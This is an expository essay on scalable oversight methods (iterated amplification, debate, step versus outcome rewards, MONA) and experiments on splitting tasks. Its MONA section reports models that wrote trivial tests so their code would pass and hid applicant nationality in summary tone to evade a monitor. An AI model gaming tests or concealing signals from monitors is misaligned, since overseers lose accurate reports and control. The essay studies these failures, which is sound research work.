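Leike and colleagues compared recursive reward modelling with training a model to imitate how an expert divides a question. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert might ask for the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. They thought that imitating such reasoning would produce agents that are easier to interpret and trust, but doubted that it would always be economically competitive, since that depends on how good the expert's reasoning is.

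*Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022) lists both methods but says the company's main direction is based on recursive reward modelling. One OpenAI model wrote chapter summaries to help people judge summaries of whole books. Another wrote critiques of its own summaries, and people who read the critiques found 50% more flaws on average.

Debate is another way for a person to get help with an evaluation. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, with no stake in the overall answer. In a debate, the debaters answer the subquestions, and training pushes each of them to defend a particular overall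 answer. Each debater therefore has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, but also to use arguments whose flaws the judge can't find.

Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP, which includes Sudoku-like puzzles. If both sides debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. PSPACE includes questions such as who wins a game of limited length when both players play perfectly. In a small experiment, a program acting as the judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two agents argued over which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

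Inverse reinforcement learning instead has the system watch what people do and infer the reward function they seem to be maximising. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Leike and colleagues point out that a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Teaching only by acting is also inefficient. Asking a machine for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making your own at eight for several days and hoping the machine draws the right conclusion.

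For tasks beyond human scale, the system would also have to infer what people would want if they could think longer or take in more information. According to Christiano and colleagues, this requires an accurate model of human thinking, and nobody can confirm the model because nobody ever observes people's true preferences. Iterated amplification avoids that inference by giving the person more help with the question and using whatever answer they reach.

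### Rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes

Researchers can also reward the intermediate steps of a task. A step reward depends on one stage of the work, while an outcome reward depends only on the final result. Two experiments on school mathematics tested whether the choice between them makes a difference.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a language model on grade-school math problems. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer. In the step-based version, it imitated complete solutions written by people. Each model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers chose one either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model. People also checked solutions with correct answers for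 faulty reasoning.

| Training | How they chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
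| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers but different amounts of bad reasoning. The reasoning figures are noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9% (faults that both annotators found) and 31.7% (faults that at least one found). In one case, the model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days.

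Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on outcomes agreed with people's step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. As a result, training the outcome-based model against this reward model, instead of directly against final answers, cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. But they warned that this might not carry over to other fields, because a wrong step in mathematics rarely leads to the right answer, whereas manipulating a user may well lead to a high satisfaction rating.

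*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison on competition-level mathematics. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model. A reward model trained on these marks estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution, so ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. When this reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

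Those two reward models had trained on different sets of solutions. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used their best step-trained model to label identical sets for smaller models, and step labels gave better results at every dataset size. However, they tested only how well a reward model selects finished solutions, and didn't use the rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions.

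*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) makes the advantage of step labels look less fundamental. It proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible situations, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. Any gap seen in practice would then probably reflect weak algorithms. A polynomial factor can still be large, though. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 100-step task would need 10,000 times as much data. The theorem also assumes that someone can provide outcome labels, which no one can do for tasks beyond human scale.

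Step rewards differ from demonstrated splits in who chooses the parts and how much context is visible for each. In both mathematics experiments, the model decided how to divide its reasoning during testing, and the people who marked steps could read everything before each one. In iterated amplification, H chooses the subquestions, and each copy of X answers one without seeing the others.

Step rewards also don't make a task easier to understand. An engineer can judge a computer chip by its size and power consumption, but Uesato and colleagues point out that judging each layout decision takes detailed expert knowledge. They suggest amplification and debate as ways for people to get the understanding that step-by-step feedback requires.

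### Checkable tasks and partial credit

In 2025 and 2026, developers relied heavily on tasks whose results a program can check. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the dominant way to train language-model agents. The agent attempts a task, and a program checks the result, for example by running tests on the agent's code or inspecting a database the agent was supposed to change. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the 2018 terminology, these are tasks where an algorithm can produce the training signal.

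Such rewards have two practical drawbacks. People have to write the tasks and the checks, which took five months for AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. And a difficult task may produce no useful feedback. A common training method has the agent make a group of attempts at the same task, then reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the group. With a success probability p and G independent attempts, this happens with probability

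p^G + (1 − p)^G

For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, that is about 66%.

Explorer-Zero, published in October 2026, uses subtasks to address both problems. One model, the proposer, explores an environment, chooses a task and carries it out. It saves a snapshot of the environment after each subtask it identifies as meaningful, and another at the end. A second model, the solver, starts from the same point and is given only the task description. It gets a reward of 1 if its final state matches the proposer's. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtask snapshots it matched along the way, so completing three out of four earns 0.75.

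Failed attempts now get different rewards if they complete different numbers of subtasks. Suppose a failed attempt completes no subtasks half the time, one subtask 30% of the time and two 20% of the time. If all eight attempts fail, the chance that they all get the same reward is 0.5^8 + 0.3^8 + 0.2^8, or about 0.4%, compared with 100% under pass-or-fail rewards.

On AppWorld, an agent trained this way completed 59.67% of the test tasks, compared with 62.65% for reinforcement learning on tasks written by people. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, a smaller agent scored 18.67 percentage points higher than the best competing method that generates its own tasks. These results reflect the whole method, including how the proposer creates tasks, so the subtask rewards account for only part of the performance.

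A model chooses these subtasks, and they make a checkable goal easier to learn. Unlike the splits in iterated amplification, they don't define the goal, so a solver that reaches the right final state by another route still gets the full reward. The partial credit also creates a small gap between the reward and the goal. Under the formula, a solver that matches every subtask snapshot but then spoils the final state gets the same reward as one that succeeds.

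### Steps that set up later rewards

Rewarding individual steps doesn't stop a learner from planning across them. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of present and future rewards, so it reinforces an early action that makes later rewards easier to get, including by corrupting the way someone awards them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it changes what training maximises at each step:

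- ordinary reinforcement learning: this step's reward + all later rewards (usually with less weight on distant ones);
- MONA: this step's reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

The overseer then has to supply the foresight. A plan gets no extra reward for benefits the overseer doesn't anticipate, so those benefits give the model no incentive to learn it.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got a reward for valid and correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on high-quality tests that it hadn't seen. Under MONA, with the same rewards for each step, the measured reward was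 lower and the code was better.

In a second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve it from the summary alone. The model wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model scored about as high as a model can without using nationality.

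The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens after the step, which rules out several popular ways of generating step rewards automatically from outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model that read the summaries, the trained model learned to signal nationality to that copy, and the hacking returned. The version of iterated amplification tested in 2018 meets the condition, because X learns each answer from the composite's answer to the same question, and nothing that happens to the answer afterwards affects that training example.

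MONA doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that returns the expected output for each known test. It can also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise better monitoring first. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

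Designers who use MONA for such systems again face the problem of splitting. They have to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and the overseer has to judge how useful that step will be to a project that may be far too large for one person to understand. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that, during training, a single approval could draw on a prediction market or even a research project.

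## What is gained if the premises hold

If people can find useful splits, and the parts fit back together with few errors into something they would endorse, specifying a task by splitting it would have four advantages over labels and rewards. A person could supervise much harder problems, a learner could master tasks that final answers alone don't teach, the learner would have no outside score to exploit in training, and people could check the reasoning as well as the result. Researchers have proved theorems about the first two. The case for the other two rests mostly on argument and a few small experiments.

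### Reach: what a limited judge can settle with help

The claim about reach comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the question. In this setting, the person is modeled as a polynomial-time program, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 characters long, a program that takes length-squared steps needs 10,000 steps, while one whose work doubles with every extra character needs about 10^30. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a person modeled this way can settle alone.

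If someone else proposes a solution, the same judge can also settle problems in NP, such as Sudoku-like puzzles. Two-player games are harder because a winning move must work against every possible reply, and the judge can't check every possible sequence of replies.

Recursive help avoids this. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. To decide whether the player to move can force a win, H asks X, for each legal move, whether the opponent could then force a win. H answers yes if there is at least one move after which the opponent could not.

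| Stones left | What H asks about | X's answers | Can the player to move win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None | No, the opponent has just taken the last stone |
| 1 | 0 stones | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1 stone, 0 stones | Yes, no | Yes |
| 3 | 2 stones, 1 stone | Yes, yes | No |
| 4 | 3 stones, 2 stones | No, yes | Yes, by taking one stone |

H never looks more than one move ahead. The same rule works for a game with 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns, which has about 10^59 possible lines of play. No copy of H reads more than 30 answers, and the chain of questions is 40 levels deep. A computer exploring this tree would need an enormous amount of time but little memory, because it can discard each line of play once it has the result. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

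Irving and colleagues point out that PSPACE can be described equivalently as adversarial games of polynomial length or as recursion of polynomial depth. Debate matches the games and amplification matches the recursion, so they expected the two methods to have similar power in theory.

Hubinger extended the comparison to other methods in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). There, a method reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a polynomial-time strategy under which any perfectly trained model answers correctly. Hubinger first showed that HCH reaches PSPACE when its members exchange ordinary text. A follow-up that July, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised this to EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

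The proof of the stronger result uses very small subquestions. A computer's run can be recorded in a table with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. If the run takes 2^100 steps, nobody could write the table down, but the question "What is in cell j at step i?" is short, since i has at most 31 digits. H can answer it from a few entries in the previous row. To learn the result of the run, H only has to ask about the last row.

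| Method | Class it reaches at least | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the person | P | Problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory |
| Imitating HCH with ordinary text, or recursive reward modelling | EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time |
| Debate in which one side can cross-examine the other | NEXP | Problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time |
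| Imitating HCH with pointers to text of any length | R | Every problem that some program is certain to settle eventually |

These results describe a perfect model, which is very different from a trained one. In the EXP proof, the answer about the last row depends on a chain of 2^100 earlier answers, all of which must be right. The person also couldn't check the answer, and would have to trust it because they somehow knew the model was perfect. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that since no physical machine can efficiently solve problems outside P, we can learn nothing about the models anyone will build from safety arguments about perfect models. Another replied that it is still useful to know where training would lead in the ideal case. I give the first commenter's argument more weight for EXP than for the game above, where the chain has only 40 links.

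The model of the person is also unrealistic. The second commenter noted that people can solve small instances of problems thought to lie outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, a problem well inside P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the problem, but people have fixed time and attention. Irving and colleagues themselves call the complexity arguments "analogies only".

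Amplification can also need a deeper tree than debate. Finding the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs takes amplification about ten levels. A debate needs only two statements, because one debater names a destination and the other wins by naming a better one if there is one. Irving and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that a person supplies the subquestions in amplification and may not think of the one that matters, while a debater can search thousands of possible objections for the decisive one. They suggest closing the gap by training the question-asking part of the system to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

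Debate may also need little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for every problem in a close relative of PSPACE, the number of queries the judge must make grows only logarithmically with the question's length. Like the earlier results, this assumes the debaters play perfectly.

### Learnability: what intermediate answers teach

Even when someone can supply correct answers to a whole task, a learner may be unable to learn from them. The standard example is the parity of a bit string. The learner is given a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count.

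Suppose the string is 10110110 and the secret positions are 1, 3, 6 and 8. They hold 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is "odd". A learner that has identified three of the four positions still does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time, so it gets no sign that it is close. With 32 bits and 16 secret positions, there are about 600 million possible sets.

Intermediate answers break the search into small pieces:

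- positions 1 and 3 hold two 1s, so their parity is even;
- positions 6 and 8 hold one 1, so their parity is odd;
- even and odd together make odd.

The first answer depends on only two positions. Even with 32 bits there are just 496 pairs, so the learner could test them all. Once it has the parities of the pairs, it can learn to combine those parities in the same way.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a simple recurrent neural network can learn the task to any desired accuracy, in a number of updates polynomial in the length of the string, if the training data include the intermediate parities. Without them, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates to do noticeably better than guessing.

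The theorem extends to every task that a computer can perform in polynomial time. Such a computation is equivalent to a circuit of simple logic gates. Each gate takes only a few earlier results as input, and its output can serve as an intermediate answer. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some of these tasks are impossible for any polynomial-time learner to learn from final answers alone.

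Wies and colleagues also tested parity on a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It learned the 32-bit version easily with intermediate answers, but had learned nothing without them after more than two million updates.

Parity makes the advantage look more general than it is. As *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out, someone with only the final answers can find the secret positions by solving a system of linear equations. The obstacle is specific to training methods that rely on gradual improvement, such as gradient descent. If some of the final answers are wrong, solving the equations no longer works, and researchers believe the problem is hard for any method.

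The gain also lies mainly in computation, much less in the number of examples. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies systems that produce an answer through a chain of steps, each generated by the same unknown rule. If the learner sees every step, the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the length of the chain. If it sees only final answers, the number may stay constant, grow in proportion to the chain's length, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the set of rules the learner chooses from. At worst, a chain 100 times as long needs roughly 100 times as many examples. That is far smaller than the exponential gap in the parity theorem, and it fits the finding of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome rewards are statistically almost as informative as step rewards. The data may contain enough information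 to identify the right rule even when no practical training method can find it.

Iterated amplification also requires the learner to stop relying on the intermediate steps, since the trained X answers directly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that this is possible for parity. They first train a simplified transformer with all the intermediate parities visible. Each later stage hides another level of the tree, starting from the bottom, until the network gives the answer in a single pass. This takes four stages for 16 secret positions, and the number of examples remains polynomial.

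Small experiments show the same benefit in models that don't write out intermediate steps. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), transformers trained only on final answers reached 66% accuracy on 8-bit parity and 50%, which is chance, on longer strings. Transformers given intermediate targets during training solved parity in 15 of 18 runs.

However, absorbing the steps can make a model less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to keep a running total that wraps round like the hours on a clock. As they removed more of the written steps, the models did worse on inputs from a different distribution, even where they still did well on familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the models may find shortcuts that work for the training inputs but generalise worse than the original procedure. A distilled X could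 have the same weakness on unusual questions.

All of these theorems assume that someone supplies correct intermediate answers. In iterated amplification, X supplies most of them, so they are correct only if X has already learned the smaller tasks. In the parity example, anyone who knows the intermediate answers for every string must know the secret positions, and so could work out the final answers too. The theorems therefore show that splitting can help a learner, but not that it lets people specify tasks they couldn't otherwise do.

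### Proxy gaming: no outside score to raise

When X is trained only to imitate the composite's answers, it has no outside score to raise. An answer that H would find more persuasive than the composite's only increases the training penalty, because it differs from what the composite wrote. X still copies H's reliance on any proxy, such as satisfaction ratings, but training does not reward X for inflating that proxy.

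Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, writing for Ought (2022), contrast this with training on outcomes, using the example of an AI business adviser that makes decisions about trades, product launches and hiring. An outcome-based adviser is trained on business returns or other long-term measures, and learns to choose whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who evaluates them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. If cutting maintenance would raise returns for as long as anyone measures them, training on outcomes rewards the adviser for cutting it, while the process-based adviser will cut it only if the supervisor would.

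They also describe an adviser between the two, which imitates human decisions but uses a predictor of long-term results to choose among several that look about equally good. This again optimises for a proxy, but only a little. By the measure OpenAI used in its summarisation work, picking the best of eight options is about 1.2 nats of optimisation, and the true objective in that work began to fall at roughly 10 nats. The safe amount will differ for other tasks.

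The protection ends when developers train X to maximise a reward learned from the composite's judgments. Splitting the evaluation into parts may catch flaws that one overall impression would miss, but it also creates more places for errors. If the final score is the sum of ten partial scores, a design can score well because of a large error in just one of them.

Giving up the outside score also means giving up the search for better answers that it allows. Irving and colleagues note that supervised learning can't go beyond its training data, except by removing unsystematic errors. X can therefore improve only as fast as the composite does. One reader of Ought's post thought that limited human supervision might be better used to specify outcomes more carefully than to design and improve complicated processes. That seems right where people can measure outcomes well, but it helps less with a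 transit system whose results take ten years to arrive.

### Inspectability: steps a person can check

Ought defines process-based systems as those built on task decompositions that people can understand, "with direct supervision of reasoning steps". Outcome-based systems learn end-to-end, with supervision only of the final result. Ought prefers process-based systems for two reasons. In the short term, they make machine learning useful for tasks without available outcomes, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long term, they avoid the catastrophes that could follow if powerful systems learned to game outcome measures.

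Both arguments depend on the assumption that checking the steps tells people something important about the result. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI made a similar case for rewarding steps in mathematics. It said the method might make models both more capable and better aligned, but that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues (2023) tried Ought's approach on questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple program that asks a language model the whole question, then compares the program's answers with correct ones. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks through a visual record of every step to find the subtask that failed, then splits or rewrites it, repeating this process until the program works well enough.

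| Task | Accuracy with less splitting | Accuracy after repeated refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a clinical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assessing whether participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The visible steps helped developers find mistakes, but the developers started from answers they already knew were wrong, which isn't possible for tasks beyond human scale. Reppert and colleagues say that most of the improvement came from helping the model use long texts better. Models that already read long documents well may gain less from the same splits.

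A written step is useful for oversight only if the model's answer actually depends on it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of getting a language model to reason before answering:

- in chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning as continuous text;
- in chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them within the same text;
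- in factored decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers each one separately, without seeing the rest.

The experiments tested whether cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes changed the final answer, and whether misleading cues could sway the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Factored decomposition produced the most faithful reasoning but the least accurate answers. Chain-of-thought decomposition came between the other two methods on both measures. Hiding the rest of the problem made the final answer depend more on the steps, but it also made the model less accurate.

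That study covered four question-answering tasks and one model, which is now more than three years old. The 2026 work on small transformers shows that a model's answers may or may not depend on the steps it writes. In *Ceiling of a Task*, models that had learned parity with a written chain of steps got every answer right on strings of 8 to 256 bits, but dropped to chance when the researchers erased the chain, so their answers did depend on it. In three other model checkpoints, no change to the chain affected accuracy. Because these experiments are specialised, we can't infer from them how often large models rely on what they write, but they show why researchers have to test for it.

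Iterated amplification makes inspection harder still, because the finished X answers without showing any steps. Developers could keep the steps visible by running the composite each time instead of X alone, but this would take several times as much compute. A reader would still see only one level of the tree, since each subanswer comes from a copy of X that shows no reasoning of its own.

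## Whether useful splits can be found

The researchers wrote a good splitting rule for each of the 2018 puzzles, but on a real task, H has to find the splits. People can split almost any task somehow, so the first premise depends on what makes a split useful.

### Strong links within parts, weak links between them

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak. He illustrated this with a building that has well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in a few hours, but the rooms take days to even out with one another. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next hour, you can ignore the other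 rooms. To predict a room's temperature over several days, you need the other rooms' average temperatures but not the temperatures of their individual cubicles.

Similarly, in a useful split of a task, most of the thinking happens within the parts, and each part needs only a short message from the others. In the permutation puzzle, that message is a single number. In the network example, it is longer because whoever looks for combined attacks needs a description of each weakness, but it is still far shorter than the log files it is based on.

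Parts of a system that exchange little information can still strongly affect each other. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's work, objects that small differences in a non-linear system can lead to large differences in outcome, which makes it hard to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. For example, if one password opens every server in a network, the servers may exchange very little information, but nobody can assess them one at a time without knowing about that password.

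It also helps to know when a part is finished. Simon described a safe whose lock has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries the 10^20 combinations blindly would need about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one by one, in about 10 × 50 = 500 attempts. The dials are just as separate in a lock without the fault, but the burglar can't solve them separately without the clicks. Similarly, a learner given only final answers to the parity problem gets no signal when a part is right.

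Other problems are hard to split usefully until someone has a particular idea. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. The obvious split is to place the first domino in each possible way and ask whether dominoes can cover the rest. Every subproblem is smaller than the original, but the number of cases grows very quickly. A shorter solution uses the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so the answer is no. A child could answer the subquestions about colour, but someone has to think of them first, and working through the domino cases doesn't help with that.

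So H needs to be able to name the helpful parts before knowing the solution. A large tree of questions has some chance of solving even the chessboard problem, because H could include a few general prompts. Asking whether some quantity is the same for every placement of a domino, for example, would probably uncover the colouring. Nobody knows how many of the insights that matter in science or policy could be found with prompts like this.

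### Why the 2018 researchers expected splits to help

By Christiano and colleagues' standard, splits can be inefficient, since ten copies of X only have to do 10% better than one. If every round of training delivered such a gain and the gains multiplied, 25 rounds would produce about an elevenfold improvement. This calculation crudely treats ability as a single number. It also assumes that splitting keeps helping as the questions get harder, which is the premise that has to be established.

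Copies can also work in sequence. H reads one answer before choosing the next subquestion, so the task doesn't have to divide into pieces that could be done in parallel. One copy can draft an argument, a second can look for the weakest step, and a third can try to repair it.

Finally, copies of one system that only answer questions might cooperate better than people do, because they have no rival interests. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though their members compete for budgets, promotions and credit.

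The comparison with organisations leaves out the years an engineer may spend learning how a project fits together. A copy of X knows only what is in its question and what it learned in training. Ought's experiments with people tested how much this difference matters.

### Ten minutes per person

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, proposed a game called relay programming. The first player gets a hard programming problem, works on it for ten minutes and passes notes to a fresh player, who also gets ten minutes. Shlegeris expected the slowdown to vary a lot between tasks. He thought building the visible part of a web application this way would take less than twice as long as usual, because the next step is generally obvious. But he thought translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French this way might be impossible.

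His sample problem was to find the smallest cube number for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are also cubes. He thought he could probably solve it alone in five hours. Before anyone had played, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long, which would mean about 1,500 players. Shah reasoned that explaining things is hard even between two copies of the same person, if only one knows the answer.

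Ought ran the game from September to November 2018, using puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. One player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. In a December 2018 update, Ought reported that 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, spending about 47 hours in total. They solved four. (Ought's final count was 103 programmers and 48 hours, with the same four solutions.)

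The relays solved only four of 40 problems, but we can't tell from this how much slower a relay is than a single person. The average problem received only about seven turns, or 70 minutes of work, and 15 problems had fewer than five attempts. Some of the players couldn't have solved these puzzles alone, and one failed relay produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001.

The longest relay passed through 41 players and never reached the answer, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. The program had grown so large that nobody could find the mistake in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing a whole turn just to read them. This participant did best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that could be done without understanding the puzzle.

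A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose a task needs T minutes of productive work, each turn lasts s minutes, and each player spends c minutes catching up. The number of players required is

T / (s − c)

If players work in ten-minute turns, a 60-minute task takes 12 players when catching up takes five minutes of each turn, and 30 players when it takes eight. If catching up takes the whole ten minutes, the relay never finishes. A good split reduces catch-up time because the next player has to read only one part.

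Ought's players found some ways to do this. They planned the next person's turn, wrote tests for parts of the program, and kept lists that separated tasks ready to start from tasks that someone still had to specify. But they needed several attempts to learn that helping the next player could be more useful than making progress themselves.

### Trees of questions

The relay let players organise their work however they liked. In a second set of experiments, Ought required participants to split questions into a tree, with each person seeing only one small workspace. Seven to ten people took part in each of seven one-hour sessions, generally with 90 seconds per workspace. They mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test.

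Groups that split up the thinking took at least one or two hours on questions that take one person five to ten minutes. They finished only a few, although Ought was confident that they could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice. Ought tentatively concluded that splitting up thinking seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

The time limit may have made the task unnecessarily hard, because people worked frantically. Ought came to prefer limiting the text entering and leaving each workspace, for example to 400 characters. This is closer to a test of Simon's condition, since it shows whether short messages between the parts are enough, without also testing how fast people can read.

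Larger trees had the same overhead. After Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting their evaluation, one tree grew to 42 subquestions. Over more than two months, 22 people completed 195 assignments on it without answering the original question. Ought called this an extreme case.

Ought had hoped that people would discover good ways of splitting questions by trying to win a game with clear rules and feedback. Instead, many participants came up with strategies that suited only that game and the music reviews it used. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, would have to concentrate on developing strategies. This is compatible with the premise, which concerns only the people who supply the training data, but it suggests that good splitting is a skill somebody has to develop for each kind of problem.

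### What crowdsourcing adds

Crowdsourcing researchers have studied the similar problem of dividing a project among strangers who each do a small piece. *Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Towne and colleagues, 2014) presents CrowdCode, a system that divides programming into short jobs, such as writing or testing a single function. A worker who needs a function that doesn't exist yet can describe what it should do, and the system turns the description into a job for somebody else. In a first trial, 12 workers wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests in 14.25 hours of combined work.

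The program was small, but the trial shows that strangers can split some programming as they work. A function's clear boundary helps. If its description specifies its inputs and outputs, the person who writes it and the person who uses it can ignore each other's code.

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) studied larger goals by following 22 workers in six online teams. Each team was developing a web application according to a workflow, a plan that divides the project into small tasks in advance. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when they learned something new. The researchers suggest that complex work may always require such changes, in which case fixed workflows can't support it.

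Iterated amplification is more flexible than a fixed workflow because H can change direction after every answer, but H can only react to what the answers contain. A copy of X that receives a badly chosen subquestion may just answer it, because it isn't told what the answer is for, whereas a web developer who finds that the agreed design won't work can tell the team if the workflow allows it.

### One part that won't split

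In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at splitting problems in general, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows this. He said his account of his intuitions was deliberately one-sided. He had also heard from a relay participant that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in one turn.

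One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who asks a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows what the contract has to achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but he expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually produce a better contract than the two of them together. Product designers and engineers have the same difficulty. He thinks nobody has found a general solution, though anyone who did could make a lot of money from it.

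The example only partly applies to copies of X. They all have the same expertise, so a tree of them would have no equivalent of the owner who doesn't know the law. But they would have been told different things about the task, and differences of this kind took up most of the relay players' time.

Another participant replied that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't, and that the value of start-ups tends to rise with the size of their staff. Wentworth answered that 100 people can do more than one because they have 100 times as many hours. For splitting to work, they must do it without any single person handling a large share of the problem. The participant then wondered whether big companies work on divisible problems by definition, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire more people.

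Simon had raised a general version of that worry. If some complex systems are not "nearly decomposable", they may largely escape our observation and understanding. So although the success of large organisations shows that many valuable tasks can be split, it doesn't show what share of tasks can be, because organisations take on the ones that suit them.

The share matters because, as Wentworth also argues, a method that relies on splitting has to work for every subproblem it meets. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide production well, and he is more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But one subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial may ruin the result. If a project has 100 essential parts, and each has an independent 99% chance of dividing well, the chance that all of them do is 37%. For 1,000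 parts, it is 0.004%.

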